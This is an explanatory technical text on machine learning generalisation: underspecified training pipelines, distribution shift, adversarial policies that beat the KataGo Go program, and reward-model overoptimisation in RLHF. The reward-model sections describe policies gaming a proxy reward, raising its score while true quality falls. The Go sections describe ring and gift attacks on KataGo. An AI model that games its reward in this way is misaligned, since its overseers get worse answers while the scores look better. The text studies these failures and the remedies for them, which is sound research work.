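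D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, first released in 2020, tested whether the seed matters on other data. They call the full procedure of training and validating a model a *pipeline*. A pipeline is *underspecified* if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. Those models may behave very differently in use. They distinguish this problem from a structural mismatch between the training data and the place of use. When hospital and disease are correlated in the training data, as in the chest X-ray studies, every model from the pipeline is likely to learn the shortcut. In an underspecified pipeline, some of the models may work well in use, but the validation score doesn't show which.

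### Fifty copies of an image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on the same ImageNet photographs with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The copies scored practically the same on the ordinary validation set. The team then ran *stress tests*, which measure how a model performs when its inputs differ from the training data in a chosen way. The tests used ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies common corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur to ImageNet's test photographs.

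D'Amour and Heller (2021) report in their summary of the work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, that accuracy among copies of the network varied by "orders of magnitude more" on some corruptions than on the clean photographs. They also tested one arbitrarily chosen copy on pixelation, contrast, motion blur and brightness. Its rank on one test was a poor guide to its rank on the others, so passing a blur test is weak evidence that a copy can handle pixelation.

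A larger model gave a similar result. D'Amour and colleagues took BiT, an image network already trained on 300 million pictures, and ran the final training on ImageNet 30 times from the same pretrained weights, with a different seed each time. The 30 versions still varied far more in accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones.

A seed can have this effect through the leftover weights in the flat-subspace example, which differ from seed to seed. In a real network, the seed can also influence which of several useful patterns the network relies on. The experiment measures the combined effect and can't separate the two.

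### Eye and skin photographs

The medical experiments used ten copies each. One pipeline detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The stress test used images from a type of camera that did not appear in the training data. The copies' AUC on these images varied more than one would expect from their scores on held-out images from the familiar cameras.

The other pipeline recognised common skin conditions. Its copies had stable accuracy overall, but their accuracy on patients with the same skin type varied from copy to copy. This evidence is weaker, partly because laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated the skin types from old photographs, and D'Amour and colleagues accept that some of the labels may be wrong. Scores for small groups are also noisy. If a copy's true accuracy is 70%, its measured accuracy on 200 patients has a standard error of about 3 percentage points,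 so two equally good copies can look different. For one of the groups, skin type II, the variation is no larger than sampling noise would produce. D'Amour and colleagues report the variation in the medical results as charts and test statistics, which makes it hard to say how much a patient's chances of a correct diagnosis depended on the seed.

The same kind of variation appeared outside imaging. Language models differed in how much they relied on links between gender and occupation, and models that predict kidney injury differed in how much they relied on data that reflected hospital routine rather than the patient's physiology.

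### Leaving the manifold or reweighting it

These stress tests probe more than one weakness. Pixelation takes an image off the data manifold, because ordinary photographs do not consist of large uniform squares. Blur and brightness changes are borderline, since real photographs can be blurred or dark, though rarely as much as in the strongest tests. A new retinal camera probably changes every pixel slightly, partly in directions in which images from the old cameras did not vary.

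The skin-type test uses only inputs on the data manifold, since patients of each type are already in the data. The test only changes how much each group counts in the average.

Suppose a group makes up 5% of patients and one copy of the network is 20 points less accurate on it than another. This lowers the first copy's overall accuracy by 1 point, but the two copies will still have the same overall score if the first is just over 1 point more accurate on everyone else. Scoring each group separately on the existing test set would reveal the difference without new images, provided that someone has recorded the groups and each is large enough. The existing test set can't reveal differences on pixelated images or images from a new camera, because it contains none.

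### Why a competent team misses the difference

Standard practice is to train a few versions of a network and ship the one with the best validation score. With 10,000 validation images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the score is 0.3 percentage points. If 50 versions differ by no more than that, picking the best score is close to picking a version at random. The chosen version may be the worst of the 50 on blurred images, and the team's records would not show that a better one existed.

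To see how differently these networks behave elsewhere, the team would have to train many copies it doesn't intend to use and test them on labelled data from elsewhere. It usually has no such data, which is often why it wanted a classifier. Unlabelled data can show where the copies disagree, but not which of them is right, and it can't reveal a mistake they may all share.

D'Amour and Heller recommend that developers write down what they need from a model beyond held-out accuracy and design stress tests for each requirement. They point out that medical reporting guidelines already include testing on outside data. Once a requirement has a measurable test, engineers can try to meet it by altering the training images, pretraining on broader data or building in knowledge of cause and effect. This approach works only for requirements someone has thought of, and they warn that the requirements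 and the world keep changing.

### Held-out accuracy as a predictor

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) give the strongest evidence against exaggerating how much networks with the same validation score differ elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from logistic regression, nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers, and evaluated them and their training checkpoints 100,000 times. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training source against its accuracy on shifted data. On many data sets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line.

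The line is straight after a *probit transform*, which replaces each accuracy by Φ<sup>−1</sup>(accuracy). The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> also appeared in the bound for the two spheres. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger step than going from 60% to 61%. R<sup>2</sup> is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Trained on | Tested on | R<sup>2</sup> | Models |
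|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Computer-rendered objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
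| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Varying the model size, regularisation, length of training or number of CIFAR-10 training images moved models along the line but not off it. An engineer who improves held-out accuracy on such data can therefore expect better accuracy on the shifted data too, although the result from the 50 copies might suggest otherwise.

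Models on the line can still be expected to lose accuracy on the shifted data. In a simulation by Miller and colleagues, the line has a slope of 0.7, so a held-out accuracy of 84% corresponds to 76% on the shifted data, 95% to 88%, and 99% to 95%. To find the slope, someone has to test at least a few models on labelled data from the new source, because a held-out score alone doesn't determine it.

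The two studies also measure different things. Miller and colleagues compare models whose held-out accuracy ranges from poor to excellent, and over such a range even a very high R<sup>2</sup> allows models with equal held-out accuracy to differ on the shifted data. If the transformed accuracies on the shifted data have a standard deviation of 0.7, an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.995 leaves a typical deviation from the line of about 0.05, or 1.4 percentage points near an accuracy of 80%. An R<sup>2</sup> of 0.94 leaves almost 5 points. D'Amour and colleagues held the validation score fixed and measured only this remaining spread. A team can therefore rely on the line to tell a bad model from a good one, but not to choose among 50 copies with equally good validation scores.

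### Where the line comes from, and noise that breaks it

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two equally common classes form round, bell-shaped clouds centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in each of *d* coordinates. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and moves the centres a distance β in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

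Φ<sup>−1</sup>(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α ÷ γ) × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(held-out accuracy).

With probability 1 − δ, the error of this approximation is at most

(β ÷ (γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) ÷ *d*).

With many coordinates, the error is small because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given weight vector. The random part of the shift therefore has almost no effect on any classifier, and the rest affects them all in the same way. With 3,072 coordinates and β ÷ (γσ) = 0.5, the error is at most 0.025 with 95% probability, which corresponds to at most one percentage point of accuracy.

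An adversary who knows the classifier can change inputs in a direction that causes errors, and the linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy elsewhere then disappears. Stutz and colleagues likewise found that held-out accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness to pixel attacks.

The model also fails when the clouds are not round and the shift adds the same amount of noise in every direction. The classifiers with weights (2, 0), (2, 3) and (2, −50) from the flat-subspace example show this. Suppose the two classes lie along the line, centred at +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the shift adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. A linear classifier's accuracy on the positive class is Φ(average score ÷ standard deviation of the score), and by symmetry its accuracy on the negative class is the same.

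| Weights | No noise | Noise along the line only | Noise in both coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| (2, 3) | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| (2, −50) | 95% | 90% | 53% |

Noise along the line hurts the three classifiers equally, so the held-out score still predicts the result. But noise off the line hurts each classifier in proportion to its leftover weight, which the held-out score doesn't measure.

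Miller and colleagues ran this comparison on CIFAR-10. They added noise of about the same size to the test images in two ways, once equally in all directions and once with the same pattern of variation as the images themselves. The R<sup>2</sup> was 0.44 for the first kind of noise and 0.93 for the second. If CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of about 28, then about 99% of the squared length of the evenly spread noise is off the manifold. This is good evidence that held-out accuracy loses much of its predictive value when inputs leave the manifold, although it does not lose all of it. (On ImageNet, each type of corruption gave a straighter line than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues leave the reason open.)

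Pretraining can also move models off the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images stayed on the line, but those trained further on the wildlife pictures followed a different one. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without further training, the networks' accuracy on new versions of the test set was closer than usual to their accuracy on the original. This suggests that training on one source causes part of the usual drop and that harder images cause the rest.

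### A new hospital for tissue slides

On some real datasets, held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data have no linear relationship. Camelyon17 consists of small patches of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, and models must classify whether each patch contains tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital outside the training data, which stains and scans its slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% held-out accuracy ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accuracy at the new hospital.

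Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so the random seed isn't the only cause. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the held-out score more informative. Strongly altering the training images reduced the variation considerably but did not eliminate it. Miller and colleagues suspect that patches from the same slide or hospital may be so similar that a large test set contains few independent examples. In a simulation with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, such a test set increased the variation.

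Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same tissue data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. (ID, or in-distribution, means from the training source, and OOD, or out-of-distribution, means from elsewhere.) They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed in their seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten new seeds and for between 1 and 10 epochs, to make 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher held-out accuracy usually had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in held-out accuracy were small, and in some cases the trend was visible only in enlarged plots.

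To get a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained last layers in groups of 24 and penalized any two in a group that responded to the same directions in the features. Accuracy at the new hospital then clearly rose with held-out accuracy at first, but fell as the classifiers fitted the training hospitals more closely.

Such a reversal requires a clue that helps at the training source and misleads elsewhere. Suppose a classifier that uses only an animal's shape is correct on 80% of pictures from any source, while one that uses only the background is correct on 90% of pictures from the training source and 30% from a new one. Selecting by validation score always picks the background classifier. Teney and colleagues call this *misspecification*, because the wrong classifier has the higher held-out score, whereas in underspecification the scores are equal. The shift in this example changes only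 how often each animal appears against each background, so it needs no unfamiliar images.

The paper argues that earlier studies missed these cases because of how they sampled models. In a single plot of all ten networks that includes only the classifiers trained for 10 epochs, the falling trends disappear and the models form a vertical line, with similar held-out accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital.

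Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations between held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data in four of five further data sets with ordinary training methods, so the penalty alone does not explain the effect. Two of these data sets showed a clear conflict, where each training run reached its best held-out accuracy and its best accuracy on shifted data at different epochs. The researchers also cite other work that found inverse relations on a subset of CIFAR images and on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Naganuma and colleagues later evaluated a wider range of training settings than usual and also found that the relation was not always a straight line. These findings do not overturn the results of Miller and colleagues for the data sets they measured. But an engineer with a new data set cannot tell in advance whether accuracy on shifted data will rise with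 held-out accuracy, fall, or show no clear relation to it.

### Markers from the last hidden layer

A test score depends only on a network's answers, but the signals inside the network for the same held-out images may show signs of failure that the score misses. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in the last hidden layer, whose signals the final layer combines into class scores. Each image gives one point in the space of these signals. Chou and colleagues call the cloud of points from one class an *object manifold*. It lies in the network's feature space, whereas the data manifold lies in the input space.

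Their markers come from asking how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds. Project all the points onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions, and let N be the smallest number of dimensions in which the clouds remain separable at least half the time. For P classes,

N = (P × D) ÷ (Ψ × (1 + 1/R<sup>2</sup>)).

R is the *effective radius*, the spread of a cloud relative to its distance from the centre of the space. D is the *effective dimension*, roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies, with more weight on the points that matter for separating the classes. Ψ is the *effective utility*, a number between 0 and 1 that is low if the network has squeezed the clouds more than it needed to separate the classes. If each cloud shrinks to a point, Ψ goes to zero.

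With two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 11. Halving D halves N, so a lower dimension makes the training classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suspected that it also makes the network worse at any other task. A network that recognises cows mainly by the grass around them may discard details of the animals that it would need to tell horses from deer.

One experiment used five types of network trained on CIFAR-10, with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay, three seeds and two optimisers. Every network had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. Each network was then frozen, and its last layer was replaced and trained on labelled images from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy was measured on new images of those classes.

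Among networks trained with plain gradient descent on random batches, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy on the new classes ranged from 0.68 for EfficientNetB0 to 0.95 for DenseNet121, according to a conference poster by Chou and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 test accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.76. Across all 16 sets of networks, which include other sizes, optimisers and new classes from ImageNet, the figures were 0.62 to 0.95 for effective dimension and −0.96 to 0.76 for test accuracy. A correlation of −0.96 would be very informative to someone who knew its sign, but the sign changes from one set to another. Low effective utility was a warning as well. (One sentence on the poster states the relation the wrong way round, but the figures on it agree with the paper.)

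For corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 images, however, where the classes stay the same and no new layer is needed, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a dependable one. This fits the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on the original and shifted data. It also means that the geometric markers can't be used as a general predictor of failure under distribution shift.

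### Two sets of weights for the same network

Chou and colleagues then tried the markers on networks that people download from PyTorch's official collection, which offers two sets of weights for each of 20 network designs. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. They used the markers to predict which set would do better with a new last layer on nine other tasks, such as recognising flowers, cars, food and skin diseases. They predicted that the older weights would do better for 14 designs and the newer ones for one, and had no clear prediction for the other five.

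For the RegNet_Y (1.6GF) network, the newer weights raise ImageNet accuracy from 78.0% to 80.9% but lower the effective dimension from 11.1 to 8.6. They also lower accuracy on aircraft types from 42.8% to 25.9%, and on car models from 53.9% to 40.6%.

Overall, the markers were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while Chou and colleagues report 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy. The two percentages seem to come from different sets of comparisons. The 126 comparisons cover 14 designs, although the markers yielded a choice for 15. The reported 37.22% matches 67 correct choices out of 180, which would cover all 20 designs. Based on the published accuracies, choosing by ImageNet accuracy is right in 40 of the markers' 126 comparisons (32%), so using the same set for both would widen the gap.

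A better benchmark is to ignore geometry and always choose the older weights, which would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The markers did better than this only because of WideResNet, the one design for which they indicated the newer weights. Eight of the 14 designs also belong to the same RegNet family, and for the largest vision transformer the markers were right on only one task in nine. The correlations among the CIFAR-10 networks are therefore stronger evidence than the markers' 73% success rate. Even these correlations hold only among trained networks of similar accuracy, since an untrained network has a high effective dimension but is useless.

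The markers weaken the claim that data from the training source give no warning, because they use no data from the new classes and still distinguish between networks that the held-out score does not. However, they forecast how useful a network's features will be after someone has collected labels for the new classes and trained a new last layer on them. A high marker does not mean that the original CIFAR-10 classifier will detect that a picture of a castle belongs to none of its classes, which is the purpose of alarms on single inputs.

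Markers of this kind also cannot detect leftover weights. When the data lie in a flat subspace, those weights do not affect any neuron's signal on the data, so they cannot affect a marker computed from those signals.

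## A Go program and a reward model: when search finds the inputs nobody tested

Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find images that fooled a classifier. Other systems run a similar search in normal use. An engineer may generate many candidates, score each one with a trained network and keep the highest-scoring ones, or train a second network to get high scores from the first. Both procedures favour inputs that the scoring network overrates, however rare those inputs are in its validation data.

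### One overrated candidate in a thousand

Suppose a scorer rates 999 candidates in 1,000 correctly and greatly overrates the other one. A validation set of 1,000 random candidates has a 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 37%, chance of containing no overrated ones. If it contains one, the measured accuracy is still 99.9%. When the scorer is used to pick the best of 10,000 random candidates, ten of them are overrated on average, and the chance that none is overrated is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. If the overrated candidates outscore all the others, the winner is almost certain to be one of them.

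How often search picks an overrated candidate depends on the size of the error. Suppose the correct scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the fault adds a fixed amount to the score of one candidate in 1,000. If it adds 1, the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates is an overrated one about 3% of the time. This rises to 30% if it adds 2, 83% if it adds 3, and 99% if it adds 4. All four faults lower held-out accuracy by the same amount because they are equally common.

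### A program that lost while certain of winning

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest Go program with public code. Its network has a *policy head*, which suggests moves, and a *value head*, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and training adjusts the value head to predict who won each game, which makes it a classifier of won and lost positions. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations and rates them with the same network. The amount of search is measured in *visits*.

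Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These adversaries could make only legal moves, and they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Training the first adversary used 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. When KataGo played without search, this adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

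Training the second adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole ring. The table gives its results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

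Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search probably helps so little because it evaluates future positions with the same faulty value head.

As with the noise images, KataGo was highly confident when it was wrong. In most of the games it lost, it predicted a win with over 99% confidence until late in the game, and its confidence often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

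Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the weakness is not specific to one network. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Professional players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

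### Rare positions and an unlearned rule

Wang and colleagues call these weaknesses "blind spots". In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *New Go-Playing Trick Defeats World-Class Go AI, But Loses To Human Amateurs*, Adam Gleave calls the strategy "off-distribution" and says that KataGo gets weaker as play moves further from the games it trained on. Calling the positions off the manifold is a loose interpretation, because Go positions are discrete and have no obvious continuous shape. The positions are also legal, so self-play could in principle produce them. In that respect they resemble the rare errors on the two spheres more than the effects of leftover weights.

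Training KataGo on more examples of the ring attack did not fix the weakness, so rarity was probably not the whole problem. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the attack.

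*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair on later networks and tried two others. One was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. The table gives win rates for new adversaries; one figure comes from the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Defended program | Attack | Won by the adversary |
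|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift", a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on positions from both attacks above | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, adversary trained separately | 81% at 512 visits |

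The gift attack took 6% as much compute as its victim's training. The two attacks on the program that had gone through nine rounds of adversarial training took 26% and less than 5%. That program usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against, so testing it only against known attacks would have made the repair look successful.

The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was at fault. The new program also lost to ring attacks. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates the program as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against opponents that play as it does is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misevaluate.

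The repairs had some effect, since the new attacks generally work less well when KataGo searches more. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more adversarial training could make KataGo require too much compute to exploit. No later published repair appears to have withstood a newly trained adversary. People find the ring variants nearly identical and equally easy to defend against, but the networks seem to have learned particular rings rather than the general rule. The rarity of rings in self-play therefore only partly explains the vulnerability.

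### Reward models

An attack on KataGo requires someone who wants to beat it, but training a language model with a reward model is itself a search for outputs that the reward model scores highly. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues that most proposals for aligning a main AI system rely on helper systems such as reward models, and that many of these proposals will fail if the helpers are exploitable.

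The most common helper is the *reward model* in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training fits the scores to the choices with the formula

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

This is softmax with two classes, so a reward model is trained as a classifier that predicts which of two answers people prefer. If one answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 88%. The held-out score is the share of new comparisons in which the reward model rates the preferred answer higher.

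Engineers then train the language model, called the *policy*, to produce answers with high scores. In *best-of-n selection*, a simpler option, the policy writes *n* answers and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Both methods make the answers less like the ones people compared.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, held out 10%, and trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the rest. They then optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and scored the answers with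 the large model. The experiment treats this score, called the *gold score*, as true quality.

They measured how far a policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over the new policy's answers of

ln(probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the starting policy).

If each answer is 400 times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 400, or about 6. For best-of-*n* selection it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 10.0 for *n* = 60,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

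best-of-*n*: R = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

The score starts at zero, and α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, or choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 lowers the gold score to 1.16, while the proxy score keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

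Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the results, but repeating the same ones four times did not.

Random errors alone do not explain the fall. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent bell-shaped noise with the same variance, quality still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the reward model may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. This is their interpretation, which they did not test separately. Like Wang and colleagues, they do not describe it in terms of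 a manifold.

One example from Gao and colleagues raises doubts about the gold score. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Of 100 answers, the proxy's top choice was about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Of 30,000, the top choice was about potholes that damage vehicles, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge". The gold model is itself a trained network and can overrate answers too. They acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people actually want.

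### How far to optimise

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, *M*. A reward model with 70 billion weights stood in for people, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. In their theory, answers have independent bell-shaped qualities with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of them is relevant to any one prompt. The average gain over the starting policy is then at most

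σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL divergence. The first term in the minimum limits how selective the policy can be, and the second limits how much the comparisons can tell it. Once *K* exceeds the second term, more optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The allowed distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify an increase in *K* of about 2.3.

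They trained 0.6-billion-weight proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the peak gold score each reached when choosing from up to 8,192 answers. A straight line in √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, a line in ln *M* explained 99.0%, and a line in *M* explained 57.1%. The first two fits are too close to establish the square root for these proxies, but the square root fitted significantly better for the larger ones. If *p* is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a modest gain from 500 times as much data.

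The theory is more useful for predicting the trend than for calculating a safe distance. Choosing from 8,192 answers gives a divergence of 8.0, while ln(300,000) is 12.6, so with *p* = 1 the peak should have stopped rising well before the largest data set. Aouad and colleagues also tested selection and reweighting of existing answers rather than reinforcement learning, and did not test human preferences.

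### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Whether a reward model's held-out accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting answers depends on how engineers use the model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on this test had a correlation of 0.87 with results on seven other benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding, when each model chose the best of 16 answers.

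They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, a common training method. Reward models with very low test scores tended to give poor results. But those with scores anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, provided that the reward model came from the same family as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. Otherwise results dropped sharply, even for some of the highest-scoring reward models. An engineer who downloads the top-scoring reward model may therefore end up with a worse policy than one who uses its training recipe to build a reward model that meets both conditions.

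One possible reason, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, is that benchmarks usually contain answers from other models, whereas in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. They also prove that accuracy can be the wrong measure even on the policy's own answers, because training speed depends on how spread out the scores are and accuracy measures only their order. If the scores of the policy's likely answers have variance *v*, the time needed to raise true quality by a given amount is at least proportional to *v*<sup>−1/3</sup>. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

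A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives almost equal scores can therefore train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. In the extreme case of the proof by Razin and colleagues, the inaccurate model ranks at most 2 ÷ *N* of all pairs correctly, where *N* is the number of possible answers. That is the share of pairs that include one particular answer, so a model could reach it by ranking one good answer correctly against the others and misordering every other pair. This part of the proof covers a simplified policy with a separate weight for every answer, but they report consistent results from experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights. The held-out score can fail to reveal slow training as well as over-optimisation, which is a different problem.

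Newer tests are designed to count the errors that matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights ranking mistakes by how much they would harm training. Its measures usually predict the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy does, although the correlation can still be weak. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out reasons before choosing an answer. On one benchmark, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also checked the reasons reached 0.95. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow makes a low correlation likely. Choosing among the 50 image classifiers with equal validation scores was difficult for the same reason.

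### A penalty for distance

The usual remedy during reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The policy then maximises

average reward − λ × KL divergence.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this limit on distance as one of the three parts of RLHF, along with collecting preferences and training the reward model. Under the best policy for this objective, each answer's probability is its starting probability times exp(*r*/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

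Suppose one answer in 1,000 is overrated by 5 points and the rest have equal scores. With a penalty weight of λ = 2, the overrated answers grow to 1.2% of the policy's output. With λ = 1 they reach 13%, and with λ = 0.5 they reach 96%. A strong enough penalty keeps them rare, but it has the same effect on equally rare answers that really are 5 points better.

Most of the experiments by Gao and colleagues used no such penalty. When they added one, the gold score at any given distance stayed the same, but the policy stopped moving sooner. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also note that a small, well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour a lot while adding little KL divergence, so a short distance does not guarantee safety.

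### Several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Like the copies of a classifier that differ only in their seeds, they may agree on familiar answers and differ on others. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining the scores come from one formula,

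combined score = −β × ln(average of exp(−*r*/β)),

where β is the strength of the distance penalty, written λ above. A very large β gives the plain average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. In between, the formula is roughly the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores. The table applies it to two invented answers, each scored by four reward models.

| Rule | Familiar answer: 2, 2, 2, 2 | Unfamiliar answer: 6, 5, 4, −3 |
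|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 3 |
| Formula, β = 10 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Formula, β = 1 | 2 | −1.6 |
| Lowest score | 2 | −3 |

The unfamiliar answer scores higher under the average and the formula with β = 10, while the familiar one scores higher under the two more cautious rules. None of these rules helps if all four models make the same mistake, such as overrating long answers because their shared training data was biased towards length. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Jacob Eisenstein and others which found, in the words of its title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

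### Fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to ask people about the new answers. Engineers stop at intervals, collect comparisons of what the policy now writes, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score is

*d*(α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*),

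which is β*d* ln *k* higher than with a single round. With β = 0.2 and *d* = 10, four rounds add 2.8. They did not test this, and it cannot hold for every *k*, because the formula promises unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds.

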